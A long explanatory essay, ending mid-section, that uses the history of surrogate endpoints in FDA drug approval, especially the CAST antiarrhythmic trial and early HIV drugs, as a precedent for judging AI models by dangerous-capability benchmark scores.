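# Surrogate endpoints in drug approval as a precedent for judging AI by benchmarks

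## What surrogate endpoints and AI benchmarks stand in for

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in a clinical trial in place of the outcome that matters to patients, because they expect the measurement to predict that outcome. Blood pressure stands in for strokes, and tumour size on a scan stands in for length of life. Drug regulators have relied on surrogates for decades, long enough to find out which ones reliably predicted patient outcomes. People who judge the safety of artificial intelligence also rely on stand-ins. They score a model on a test and use the score to infer what might happen once the public has the model.

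In July 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Lipfendra, Merck's daily pill for high cholesterol. According to the FDA (2026), the two trials behind the decision enrolled 3,207 adults already taking the highest statin dose they could tolerate. The main endpoint in both trials was the change in LDL ("bad") cholesterol after 24 weeks. Compared with placebo, the pill lowered LDL by 56 percent in one trial and 59 percent in the other. People lower LDL to prevent heart attacks and strokes, but Merck did not design these trials to show an effect on either. According to BioSpace's *Merck dives into cholesterol with first FDA approval for oral PCSK9 inhibitor*, the company is still evaluating the pill's effect on cardiovascular illness and death.

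An AI developer may go through a comparable process before releasing a new language model. Testers ask the model questions about, say, how to grow and handle dangerous viruses, and count the correct answers. Nobody tries to make a weapon, but if the score is below a threshold the company set beforehand, the company concludes that the model would give little help to someone who wanted to make one, and releases it.

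### Biomarkers, surrogates and their grades

Much of the drug vocabulary comes from the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary maintained by the joint Biomarker Working Group of the FDA and the National Institutes of Health. It defines a biomarker as a characteristic measured as an indicator of normal biology, disease or the body's response to a treatment, such as a protein in the blood or a shadow on a scan. Clinical endpoints, such as death, a heart attack or loss of memory, measure how a person feels, functions or survives, which a biomarker never does. A surrogate endpoint is nearly always a biomarker that investigators use in a trial in place of the clinical endpoint. Most biomarkers are never used this way, and many that work well for diagnosis would be poor surrogates.

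The FDA sorts surrogates by how much evidence connects them to the clinical endpoint. On its page FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* the agency gives three grades:

- A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation.
- A reasonably likely surrogate has a strong rationale in biology or epidemiology, but too little clinical data to settle the matter.
- A validated surrogate has a clear mechanism behind it and clinical data that strongly support the claim that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific clinical benefit.

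A surrogate's grade determines which type of approval it can support. Under the statutory definition in FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, a marker "known to predict clinical benefit" can support traditional approval, and one reasonably likely to predict it can support accelerated approval. A candidate surrogate can't support either type.

The FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guidance for drug companies, gives examples of surrogates that vary in strength. Many different drugs that lower blood pressure have been shown to reduce strokes and cardiovascular disease, so blood pressure can support traditional approval. The extent of inflammation or scarring in the liver is considered reasonably likely to predict long-term benefit in one form of fatty liver disease. Body temperature during an infection is close to useless as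 a surrogate, because a drug can reduce fever without treating the infection. Each of these judgments applies only to a defined use, so a surrogate that the FDA accepts for one disease or class of drug may mean little for another.

The evidence for a surrogate endpoint described as "validated" may be weaker than the word suggests. *Confirming Hope*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, points out that the FDA's public table lists over 200 surrogates without indicating how strong the evidence is for any of them. According to the medical news site MDedge, Joshua Wallach's group searched for meta-analyses (studies that pool many trials) of the surrogates in use for more than three dozen chronic diseases other than cancer. The group found none for 59 percent of the surrogates, and few of the meta-analyses it did find reported high-strength evidence of a link with clinical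 outcomes. A missing meta-analysis does not prove that a surrogate is bad. FDA officials have said that they also weigh mechanistic evidence and the agency's own analyses of trial data, although outsiders cannot check the work that the agency has not published.

### The two routes to approval

On the traditional route, which Lipfendra took, a company files evidence that its drug is safe and effective. The legal standard for effectiveness is "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled clinical investigations. As a rule this has meant at least two pivotal trials, the main trials supporting approval, but the FDA applies the rule flexibly. CenterWatch's *Surrogate Endpoints, Fewer Trials Continue to Back Novel Drug Approvals* reports that 28 of the 49 novel drugs approved in 2020 had only one. These trials may use a clinical endpoint or a validated surrogate. If they use a validated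 surrogate, the company ordinarily doesn't have to do a further study to show that patients do better.

Accelerated approval is for drugs that treat a serious condition and offer patients a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The FDA wrote it into its regulations in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, and Congress put it into law in 1997. The FDA holds these drugs to the same statutory standards of safety and effectiveness as any other, and the company must still show convincingly that the drug affects its endpoint. The evidence is weaker for the link between the endpoint and the patient's benefit, though the company must submit evidence for that link too.

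The FDA treats the strength of the link between a surrogate and the clinical outcome as a matter of judgment. Reviewers consider whether the biology is plausible and what epidemiology and earlier trials have found. Proof that the drug does something in the body is not enough. The strongest support comes from studies of several treatments in which larger changes in the surrogate went with larger improvements in the clinical outcome, which statisticians call trial-level surrogacy. For rare diseases such data often do not exist, and reviewers rely on animal models, natural history and whatever clinical data there are. The company may also use an intermediate clinical endpoint, which measures a real but early or partial effect on patients, such as a short-term improvement in a chronic disease.

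In return for early approval, the company promises a confirmatory trial, a later study that must show whether the expected benefit is real. By the day of approval, the FDA sets conditions for the trial, which may include enrolment targets and a completion date. A law Congress passed for 2023 lets the agency require the trial to be under way before approval, and the agency says in the draft guidance that it intends to do so except in limited circumstances. The company reports on progress about every 180 days, and the FDA publishes the information. Meanwhile, the drug's label must describe any uncertainty about the benefit.

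If the trial confirms the benefit, the FDA releases the company from the requirement, and the approval becomes in effect a traditional one. If things go otherwise, the agency may withdraw the approval by an expedited procedure, on any of four grounds:

- the company does not pursue the required study with due diligence;
- the confirmatory trial fails to verify the benefit;
- other evidence indicates that the drug is not safe or effective in its approved use;
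- the company puts out false or misleading promotional material about the drug.

The word "may" means that a failed trial does not automatically end an approval. The guidance was still a draft in May 2026, according to Clinical Leader (2026), but the grounds for withdrawal are in the statute.

In September 2026 the FDA gave accelerated approval to camizestrant, AstraZeneca's pill for a type of advanced breast cancer, for patients whose blood test shows a mutation that makes standard hormone treatment less effective. The Los Angeles Times' *Camizestrant Approved on ESR1 Blood Test* (2026) reports that in the 315-person trial, patients who switched to camizestrant went a median of 16.0 months before their cancer progressed or they died, against 9.2 months for patients who stayed on their existing treatment. This measure is progression-free survival, which trials often use in place of overall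 survival. FDA reviewers had noted that the trial did not test whether switching drugs at the first sign of the mutation is better than waiting until a scan shows growth, and an advisory committee had voted 6 to 3 that the benefits did not outweigh the risks. The FDA approved the drug anyway and required confirmatory studies.

### Why trials use surrogates, and how often

Some outcomes take years to appear. McIntyre (2024), in *Surrogate endpoints*, observes that in fatty liver disease it could take a decade or more to learn whether reversing the scarring prevents later complications. Patients who are ill now cannot reasonably wait that long. Other outcomes are rare. The biostatistician Thomas Fleming gave an example in a talk included in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). To test whether an antimicrobial prevents bloodstream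 infections with a certain resistant gut bacterium, researchers would need more than 1,000 patients, so they were tempted to check instead whether the bacterium was gone from the gut.

Researchers also use surrogates for ethical reasons. Fleming described a planned trial of gamma-interferon in children with chronic granulomatous disease, an immune disorder that leaves them open to serious infections. The researchers did not want to give half of the children three placebo injections a week for a year, so they proposed to measure how well the children's cells killed bacteria instead. In the end they ran the year-long trial because they feared the laboratory measure would mislead them, which it would have done.

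The FDA now approves a large share of new drugs on the basis of surrogate endpoints. Pharmacy Times' *Frequent use of surrogate markers could create uncertainty for breakthrough designated drugs* reports that surrogates were the basis for 113 of 157 approvals (72 percent) between 2013 and 2023 of drugs designated "breakthrough" therapies, a label for drugs with early signs of a substantial improvement. These included all 52 accelerated approvals and 61 of the 105 traditional ones. Breakthrough drugs are a select group, though. For novel drugs in general, McIntyre gives 48 percent in 1995–1997 and 60 percent in 2015–2017, and in cancer the share reached 94 percent in 2020. Figures also vary with what people count. In 2020, surrogates were the main endpoint in 34 of the 75 pivotal trials (45 percent) behind all novel drugs, according to CenterWatch.

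Only a minority of drugs approved on surrogate endpoints come with a commitment to confirm their benefit later. *Clinical Trial Evidence Supporting FDA Approval of Novel Agents in 2024*, by Sanchez, Wright and Agboola, reports that 19 percent of the 54 drugs studied had accelerated approval. The FDA required a follow-up study of effectiveness for just four of the 61 breakthrough approvals that took the traditional route on surrogates alone. Cancer drugs follow the same pattern. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes an analysis of 385 approvals from 2006 to 2025, most of which were regular approvals, based on surrogate endpoints, of existing drugs for further uses. Anyone who cites drug regulation as a model of "approve early, confirm later" is therefore citing the exception, because the FDA more often accepts the surrogate without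 requiring later confirmation.

### How a surrogate fails

In 1996 Fleming and fellow biostatistician David DeMets listed the ways a surrogate can mislead. Writers often condense the list to three, but the diagram that the Institute of Medicine adapted from the 1996 article has four, and the fourth matters for AI.

A surrogate may rise and fall with the outcome without helping to cause it, a problem Fleming sums up as "a correlate does not a surrogate make". For example, pregnant women with HIV who have a low count of CD4 cells (a type of immune cell) are more likely to pass the virus to the child. Doctors can raise the count with a drug called interleukin-2, but this doesn't change the risk of transmission, because the count is not part of the mechanism.

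A disease may cause harm by several routes, only one of which runs through the surrogate. If a drug blocks only that route, the patient benefits less than the surrogate measurement suggests. For example, a drug that clears the bacterium from the gut may leave it on the skin, from where it can still reach the blood.

The treatment may also work by a path that the surrogate misses, as happened with gamma-interferon. Early results from the trial showed a 70 percent reduction in the clinical endpoint but no effect on the surrogate, bacterial killing in the laboratory. Had the researchers relied on the surrogate, they would have rejected an effective drug.

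Finally, the treatment may have side effects outside the disease process that the surrogate does not capture. Drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats are the best-known case. Fleming gives another example, the anaemia drug Epogen, which stimulates red cell production. In patients with end-stage kidney disease, every 10-point rise in hematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood) was associated with a 30 percent lower risk of death. A high dose of Epogen raised hematocrit by nearly 10 points more than the standard dose, so researchers could expect at least 25 percent fewer deaths. Instead, deaths rose by 30 percent, probably in part because the drug promoted blood clots. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with better outcomes, but the treatment still makes outcomes worse.

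A surrogate that has worked for older drugs can still mislead for a new one. Statins had lowered LDL cholesterol and saved lives, and lipid levels looked like a dependable surrogate until torcetrapib, a drug with a different mechanism, improved both LDL and HDL ("good") cholesterol but increased deaths, heart attacks and strokes. Fleming calls the step from an established drug class to a new one "bridging", and would ideally validate a surrogate separately for each class.

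### The same parts in AI testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which people score AI models, such as exam questions or software bugs to fix. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. It may be a benchmark or a looser exercise in which experts probe the model for days. A threshold is the level of capability, often tied to a test result, at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a release. Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with the other resources they have, such as a search engine and a textbook.

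With these terms the drug vocabulary maps onto AI as follows.

| Drug approval | AI testing |
|---|---|
| The drug | The AI model |
| Surrogate endpoint | Score on a benchmark or dangerous capability evaluation |
| Effect on the surrogate, compared with placebo | Uplift on a test task, compared with people's other means |
| Smallest effect that the FDA will accept | Threshold |
| Clinical endpoint | Harm in the world, such as an attack that someone carries out with the model's help |
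| Approval | Release |

The analogy between surrogate endpoints and benchmarks is inexact in places. A drug trial measures a difference between two groups of people, while a benchmark score measures how one model performed, such as answering 70 percent of the questions correctly. The score alone doesn't show how much the model adds for a person who also has the internet. A study that randomly assigns people to work with or without the model is much closer to a drug trial, but it still measures performance on a task in a safe setting rather than actual harm.

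Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. A virology quiz with wrong answers in its key, or one that a model can pass by spotting patterns in the answer options, does not measure knowledge of virology. This question comes before the question of how such knowledge relates to harm.

The four ways a surrogate endpoint can fail also apply to AI benchmarks. Scores on a virology quiz might track danger only because larger models are more capable overall. Knowledge might be only one of several things needed to make a weapon, so a model with a top score would help very little if the hard part is manual skill or access to materials. The model might help in a way the quiz doesn't test, such as working out from a photograph why an experiment went wrong. It might also cause harm unrelated to the hazard the testers had in mind.

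The main difference between the two fields is that a drug surrogate usually stands for benefit, while a dangerous capability score stands for harm. Medicine also has measures of harm. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group defines a safety biomarker as one that indicates the likelihood, presence or extent of toxicity, and doctors use one when they take an electrocardiogram before starting a patient on camizestrant, as its label requires. But the drugs in the cases that follow won approval because a surrogate improved, whereas a developer releases a model because its dangerous capability score stayed low.

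This changes the consequences of missing an effect. When a drug works in a way the surrogate misses, as gamma-interferon did, patients will probably lose a useful treatment. When an AI model helps someone cause harm in a way the test misses, the developer releases a dangerous model believing it is safe. The incentives change too. A drug company has good reason to measure its surrogate well, because careless measurement tends to blur a real effect and lose the company its approval. An AI developer that tests carelessly, with poor prompts or too few attempts per question, will tend to get a lower score, which makes it easier to release the model.

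## Antiarrhythmic drugs and the CAST trial

In the 1980s doctors commonly gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, because survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute started the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in 1987 to test whether the treatment saved lives. Within two years the investigators had stopped two of the three drugs, because patients taking them were dying at more than twice the rate of patients on placebo.

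### Why doctors treated extra beats

A heart attack kills part of the heart muscle and often disturbs the electrical signals that coordinate the rest. This commonly causes ventricular extra beats, in which one of the heart's main pumping chambers contracts too early. Many people don't notice these beats, or feel only a flutter. Doctors feared that an extra beat could set off ventricular fibrillation, in which the muscle quivers and pumps no blood. A patient in fibrillation soon dies unless someone shocks the heart back into rhythm.

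According to the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 8 to 15 percent of patients who recovered from a heart attack died within the following year, about half of them suddenly. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989), an editorial by the cardiologist James Maloney, said that earlier studies had linked frequent extra heartbeats to a higher risk of death, whether or not the heart also pumped weakly. Doctors could count the extra beats with a portable recorder, and several drugs reduced the count. Many cardiologists concluded that the drugs would prevent deaths, an idea known as the suppression hypothesis.

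Nobody had shown that the conclusion was true. Of the antiarrhythmic drugs tested in heart attack survivors, only beta-blockers had reduced deaths, and they have many other effects on the heart. According to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*, a systematic review in 1983 found no evidence that drugs for suppressing abnormal rhythms lowered death rates. The Institute still considered the question open, because most of the trials were small and had not selected patients with frequent extra beats. The doses may also have been wrong, and some patients may have stopped taking their pills because of side effects.

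*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's account of how suppressing extra heartbeats became an accepted endpoint. The FDA and drug companies organised a conference to decide whether companies had to show fewer deaths or only fewer extra beats. Joel Morganroth, the cardiologist who led the expert panel, had support from several companies. By Holman's account, most of the speakers favoured the cheaper endpoint, and Morganroth prevented critical discussion of it. The FDA accepted suppression, although several of its own people acknowledged that it did not guarantee a benefit. Even Bernard Lown, a leading advocate of the idea that extra beats bring on sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment. Leefmann assumes Holman's history is correct and does not check it, so the claims about Morganroth's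 conduct rest on Holman's reading.

### What the FDA approved, and who took the drugs

Bristol-Myers sold encainide as Enkaid, and Riker sold flecainide as Tambocor. The FDA advisers who considered encainide relied on four trials with about 450 patients in total, according to *B-M's Enkaid Should Be Approved for Symptomatic Ventricular Arrhythmias* in the trade newsletter Pink Sheet. In one trial, 125 patients took encainide or a placebo for two weeks. Extra beats fell by a median of 86 percent on the highest dose and rose by 11 percent on placebo. If encainide had raised the death rate in this trial by as much as the drugs later did in CAST, it would have caused less than one extra death, too few to detect.

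The advisers unanimously recommended encainide for ventricular arrhythmias that cause symptoms. They thought there was too little evidence to recommend it for life-threatening arrhythmias, partly because only 18 patients with those arrhythmias had recordings from both before and after treatment.

The FDA approved flecainide in 1985 and encainide in December 1986, and both were eventually labelled for the same two uses. One was life-threatening arrhythmias, such as a sustained and dangerously fast ventricular rhythm. The other, as Maloney summarised it, was less severe ventricular arrhythmias that caused symptoms, if the doctor judged the benefit worth the risk. The labels therefore did not cover patients without symptoms unless their arrhythmias were life-threatening. Moricizine (Ethmozine), the third drug in CAST, did not yet have FDA approval when the trial began. Its maker later said it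 had never labelled or marketed the drug for arrhythmias that were not life-threatening, according to Pink Sheet's *Bristol-Myers Squibb Phasing Out Enkaid*.

Doctors wrote 586,000 prescriptions for encainide and flecainide in 1987 and 790,000 in 1988, according to Pink Sheet's *Bristol-Myers' Enkaid, Riker's Tambocor Will Be Indicated Only for Life-Threatening Arrhythmias*. By April 1989 about 200,000 people were taking one or the other. Robert Temple, who headed the FDA office responsible for the drugs, said only a small portion of this use was for life-threatening arrhythmias. Some of the rest was within the label, which also covered milder arrhythmias with symptoms. The prescription figures do not separate those patients from patients without symptoms, so the off-label share cannot be calculated from them.

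The companies encouraged use in milder cases. At a hearing in April 1991, a House subcommittee released FDA documents about Bristol-Myers's launch brochure for encainide. As Pink Sheet reported, FDA staff had told the company that the brochure was unacceptable. Raymond Lipicky, who ran the FDA division for heart drugs, thought it implied that anyone taking quinidine, an older drug, should switch to encainide. He felt that spreading this idea among doctors would be a tragedy. But FDA staff also told the company that the agency probably wouldn't seize the drug if the campaign went ahead, and the company ran the campaign almost unchanged. Temple testified that the FDA had trouble objecting because it had approved the use it thought the companies overemphasised.

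### How the trial worked

CAST enrolled people who had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra ventricular beats an hour. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the investigators excluded anyone whose arrhythmia had caused fainting or near-fainting. The remaining patients had mild symptoms or none.

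Each patient began with an open-label phase, in which doctors and patients knew which drug the patient was taking. Doctors looked for a drug and dose that suppressed the patient's arrhythmia, which meant reducing extra beats by at least 80 percent and runs of fast beats by at least 90 percent, according to Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995), in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase and 1,727 of them, or 75 percent, had responded to a drug and gone on to the main trial, according to the investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989). The investigators randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a matching placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which one a patient was taking.

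The original hypothesis was one-sided. It predicted that suppressing the extra beats would decrease mortality, and it did not distinguish harm from a lack of benefit. The investigators planned to enrol 4,400 patients and did not expect to finish before 1992. An independent safety board checked the results as they came in.

### The results

In April 1989 the board was surprised to find that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs that month. The final analysis covered slightly more patients, followed for an average of ten months. NEJM Journal Watch gives its totals as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The investigators' abstract, reproduced in the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, breaks down the deaths by cause.

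| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Of the patients on the drugs, 8.3 percent died, compared with 3.5 percent of those on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. In the preliminary analysis, the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 2.5 (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Trials that stop early because of a large difference tend to exaggerate it, but even the low end of that interval is a 60 percent increase in the risk of death.

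The two groups did not differ in non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure, angina or new heart attacks, so a doctor watching for warning signs would have seen little. A doctor with 20 such patients might have had one extra death, when some deaths were expected anyway.

Moricizine had not yet caused concern, and the investigators continued with it alone in a second trial, CAST-II. They changed the protocol to recruit patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). They also compared moricizine with a placebo from the first dose. The original trial had no placebo group during its open-label phase, so the investigators could not tell whether the drugs caused the deaths in those first weeks.

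The change exposed an excess of deaths among patients in their first two weeks on moricizine, which the first design could have missed, and the investigators stopped CAST-II in August 1991. The drug showed no benefit in patients who got through those weeks. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010), the long-term phase ended with 49 deaths or cardiac arrests due to arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

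Epstein, Hallstrom and colleagues (1993) later analysed the three drugs together, as originally planned, in *Mortality following ventricular arrhythmia suppression by encainide, flecainide, and moricizine*. After one year, 90 percent of patients taking one of the drugs were alive, compared with 95 percent of those on placebo.

### How a drug that quiets extra beats can kill

All three drugs block sodium channels, the pores through which sodium enters heart cells and makes them fire. With fewer channels available, an irritable patch of muscle is less likely to start an extra beat. But the electrical signal also travels more slowly, and cells take longer to become ready to fire again.

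Normally a signal spreads across the heart and dies out because the cells behind it are still recovering. An extra beat that starts at the edge of the recovering cells can't pass through them, but it can travel the other way, through cells that have already recovered. If it moves slowly enough, the cells that blocked it will have recovered by the time it comes round, so it can pass through them and circle again. This circling, called re-entry, makes the heart beat much too fast and can break up into fibrillation. Scarred muscle makes re-entry more likely because signals take slow, winding routes through it.

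*Proarrhythmic response to sodium channel blockade* (1991) describes a theoretical model in which blocking sodium channels widens the brief window when an extra beat can start re-entry. A patient on the drug has fewer extra beats, but each one that still occurs is more dangerous. In the model, sodium channel blockade causes both effects, so the drugs that suppress extra beats best also leave the heart most vulnerable to those that remain. If the model is right, choosing among these drugs by the surrogate, suppression of extra beats, would tend to favor the more dangerous ones.

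Greenberg and colleagues proposed that encainide and flecainide made a new loss of blood supply to the heart more likely to be fatal. The CAST figures are consistent with this. Non-fatal heart attacks were about as common on the drugs as on placebo, but 11 patients on the drugs died of shock after a new heart attack, compared with 3 on placebo.

The explanation is still incomplete. The CAST investigators wrote that the mechanism was unknown. Packer, Munger and colleagues (1997), in *Mechanism of lethal proarrhythmia observed in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, note that in experiments on hearts damaged by an earlier attack, the drugs had consistently made arrhythmias easier to trigger, but these arrhythmias were relatively stable, unlike the kind that kills within minutes.

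### Every patient had responded to a drug

Every patient in the main comparison of encainide and flecainide had already met the surrogate endpoint, because the investigators had recorded each patient's heartbeat, tried a drug and confirmed that it suppressed the extra beats. Supporters of the treatment therefore could not blame the deaths on drugs that failed to suppress the beats or on patients who had too few extra beats to begin with, as they could after the earlier trials. However, the investigators confirmed suppression only at the start, so the selection alone does not show that it lasted for the full ten months.

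The comparison was fair because the placebo patients had also responded to a drug before they switched to placebo. Comparing responders with non-responders might have made the drugs look good. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, point out that deaths from arrhythmia were unusually rare in the placebo group, about as rare as in earlier trials among heart attack survivors without ventricular arrhythmias. One possible reason is that hearts whose extra beats respond to treatment are healthier to begin with. If so, responders would tend to live longer even if the drug did nothing for them.

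CAST could not separate the effect of suppressing extra beats from the drugs' other effects, so suppressing them by some harmless means might still save lives. But doctors had to decide whether to give these drugs to these patients, and the trial showed that they should not.

An AI benchmark can have the same problem. Careful testing makes the score more accurate, just as careful recording gave an accurate count of extra beats, but an accurate score may still not predict what happens when people use the model.

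### How many people died outside the trial

Writers often claim that antiarrhythmic drugs killed tens of thousands of Americans. One source, Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicine*, put the toll at more than 50,000 over the two years when CAST was enrolling patients. *Testing Treatments* repeats an estimate of tens of thousands of deaths a year at the peak in the late 1980s, and compares the annual toll with the total number of Americans killed in action in Vietnam. At the 1991 hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Ted Weiss, cited a much lower estimate of up to 3,000 deaths among patients who took encainide or flecainide for arrhythmias that weren't life-threatening. That estimate came from an informal survey of cardiologists, who could not have known which of their patients would have survived without the drug.

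The high estimates of deaths depend on more than the CAST results. In CAST the drugs caused about 4.8 extra deaths per 100 patients over ten months. If all 200,000 people taking encainide or flecainide in April 1989 had faced the same extra risk, the drugs would have killed about 10,000 of them in ten months, or nearly 12,000 in a year. But many users may not have resembled the CAST patients, and some may never have had a heart attack. Reaching 50,000 deaths in two years requires adding deaths from older antiarrhythmic drugs, which CAST did not test. Moore's figure covered antiarrhythmic drugs in general, so writers who attribute it to encainide and flecainide alone go well beyond the evidence.

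Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, checked Moore's claim against national death rates. Deaths from coronary disease fell steadily, from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 110 in 1988, when sales of the two drugs peaked, and 103 in 1990, after sales had collapsed. The researchers found no temporary rise in the death rate and concluded that the data ruled out an extra 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year.

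Their test is useful evidence against a sudden wave of deaths from the new drugs. But total sales of this broad class of antiarrhythmics did not rise when encainide and flecainide arrived, because the new drugs partly replaced older ones. If the older drugs were also killing patients at a similar rate, the national trend would have looked just as smooth. Anderson and Pratt also had a stake in the question, since Anderson was a co-author of the 1993 CAST analysis and Pratt had chaired the FDA's advisory committee on heart drugs. Encainide and flecainide plausibly killed thousands of people, but nobody has measured the number.

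### The case for the doctors who prescribed

Doctors who prescribed these drugs were treating people at risk of sudden death, and they had expert support. In November 1988, five months before encainide and flecainide were stopped in CAST, FDA advisers voted 8 to 0 to recommend indecainide, a similar drug, even for benign extra beats. Pink Sheet's *Lilly's Decabid (Indecainide) Should Be Approved* quotes one adviser, Milton Packer, who was impressed that patients had fewer palpitations and a better quality of life. Patients feel relief from palpitations directly, so a doctor treating palpitations was not relying only on a surrogate.

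The safety record also looked reassuring. According to Pratt and Moye, the companies' databases covered more than 3,000 patients and gave no sign of such a danger. It emerged only when CAST compared the drugs with placebo in a randomised trial. The CAST patients were supposed to be at low risk of drug-induced arrhythmias, and the excess deaths on encainide and flecainide occurred throughout follow-up, so close observation during the first days of treatment would not have caught most of them.

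This defence is weaker for patients who had no symptoms, because their only possible gain was a longer life, and no trial had shown that the drugs prolonged life. Cardiologists also knew that the drugs could make arrhythmias worse. *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats* (1985) reported that 98 percent of the 65 cardiologists who answered its survey had seen this in their own patients. Cardiologists therefore had reason to doubt the treatment, but not to expect that it would more than double the death rate.

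### What changed afterwards

Within days after CAST stopped testing the two drugs, the FDA and the manufacturers removed milder arrhythmias from the approved uses on both labels and wrote to doctors, many of whom had already heard the news from frightened patients. The drugs kept their approval for life-threatening arrhythmias because CAST had not included patients with them. The FDA's advisers had once found the evidence for that use of encainide insufficient. Sales of this type of antiarrhythmic fell by 75 percent, according to Anderson and colleagues. Bristol-Myers Squibb withdrew encainide in December 1991 without an order from the FDA, citing the growing number of alternatives and uncertainty about what CAST meant.

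The FDA also had to decide what the result meant for drugs that CAST had not tested. Some of their manufacturers had written to doctors suggesting these drugs for patients like those in the trial. In October 1989 the FDA's advisers voted 7 to 3 to limit two similar drugs, indecainide and propafenone, to life-threatening arrhythmias, according to Pink Sheet's *Lilly Decabid and Knoll Rythmol Use Should Be Limited to Life-Threatening Arrhythmias*. Temple said the FDA did not have enough data to rule out a similar result for them. The companies thus lost a use for their drugs because they could not show it was safe, although nobody had shown it was dangerous. The advisers let older types of antiarrhythmic keep their use for arrhythmias with symptoms, but wanted those labels to state that "no benefit with respect to mortality has been shown for any anti-arrhythmic drug".

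Some cardiologists now think the profession has applied CAST's findings too widely. Flecainide is still on the market, with a boxed warning based on the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the warning for patients with an earlier heart attack and a weakened heart, but objects that doctors have extended it to other heart conditions without direct evidence. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* adds that only 19 percent of CAST patients had had a catheter procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, and only 19 percent had had bypass surgery, so patients treated today may face a different risk. Nobody can settle this from the CAST data, because the trial measured the drugs' effect on deaths only in the kind of patient it enrolled.

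## HIV drugs: from CD4 counts to viral load

While heart patients in CAST were dying on drugs that suppressed their extra beats, people with AIDS were pressing the FDA to approve drugs sooner, which in practice meant relying more on surrogates. HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, infects and destroys CD4 cells, which the body needs to fight infection. The FDA approved the first HIV drug because it prevented deaths, others because they raised the number of CD4 cells in the blood (the CD4 count), and later ones because they lowered the amount of HIV in the blood (the viral load). HIV's reputation as the case in which surrogates worked is fair for viral load, but the CD4 count has a more mixed record.

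### Zidovudine and didanosine

The first HIV drug, zidovudine (AZT), did not need a surrogate endpoint. Its first placebo-controlled trial enrolled patients who had AIDS or were close to it. *Concorde* (Concorde Coordinating Committee, 1994), the report on a later trial, notes that zidovudine significantly reduced deaths in the first trial over an average follow-up of only four months. The FDA approved the drug in 1987.

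In October 1988 the FDA issued an interim rule to speed up approval of drugs for life-threatening or severely debilitating illnesses. According to Pink Sheet's *FDA Accelerated Approval Reg Requires Replication of Phase II Findings* (1988), companies would ordinarily still have to repeat, in a second study, the main results of their Phase II trials, the mid-sized trials that usually come before the largest ones. No regulation yet defined when a surrogate was good enough.

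The FDA faced that question in 1991, when Bristol-Myers Squibb applied to sell didanosine (ddI), a drug in the same class as zidovudine. The agency's advisers had agreed in February that the CD4 count was an acceptable main endpoint but not a complete surrogate, according to Pink Sheet. They met in July to consider didanosine, less than three and a half months after the application arrived. Kessler (1991), the FDA commissioner, told them that the agency had learned much from the AIDS community and had to be accountable for its actions.

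The clinical trials were still running, so the advisers relied mainly on surrogates, especially CD4 counts. According to Pink Sheet's *Bristol-Myers Squibb's Videx (ddI) Recommended for Approval in Treating AIDS*, they first voted 5 to 2, with one abstention, to recommend ddI for adults and children with AIDS. They then narrowed the recommendation to patients who could not tolerate zidovudine or did not respond to it. BioWorld reported that they also asked for a chance to rescind the decision when more data arrived. Kessler assured them that the FDA would withdraw the drug if it did not work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Urges FDA to Allow New AIDS Drug on Market*.

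The FDA approved didanosine in October 1991. In the approval letter, which Pink Sheet quoted, the agency asked the company to present clinical data by the following spring and recorded an understanding that the company would withdraw the drug quickly if the data showed no benefit. In April 1992 the advisers saw preliminary results from a trial that compared didanosine with continued zidovudine, and they felt that the findings confirmed the approval. CD4 counts had correctly predicted that didanosine would help patients, but one adviser, Theodore Eickhoff, still called the meeting's discussion of them a "litany of discomfort", according to Pink Sheet.

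### The 1992 rule

The FDA proposed accelerated approval in April 1992 and published the final rule that December, for serious diseases in general and not only AIDS.

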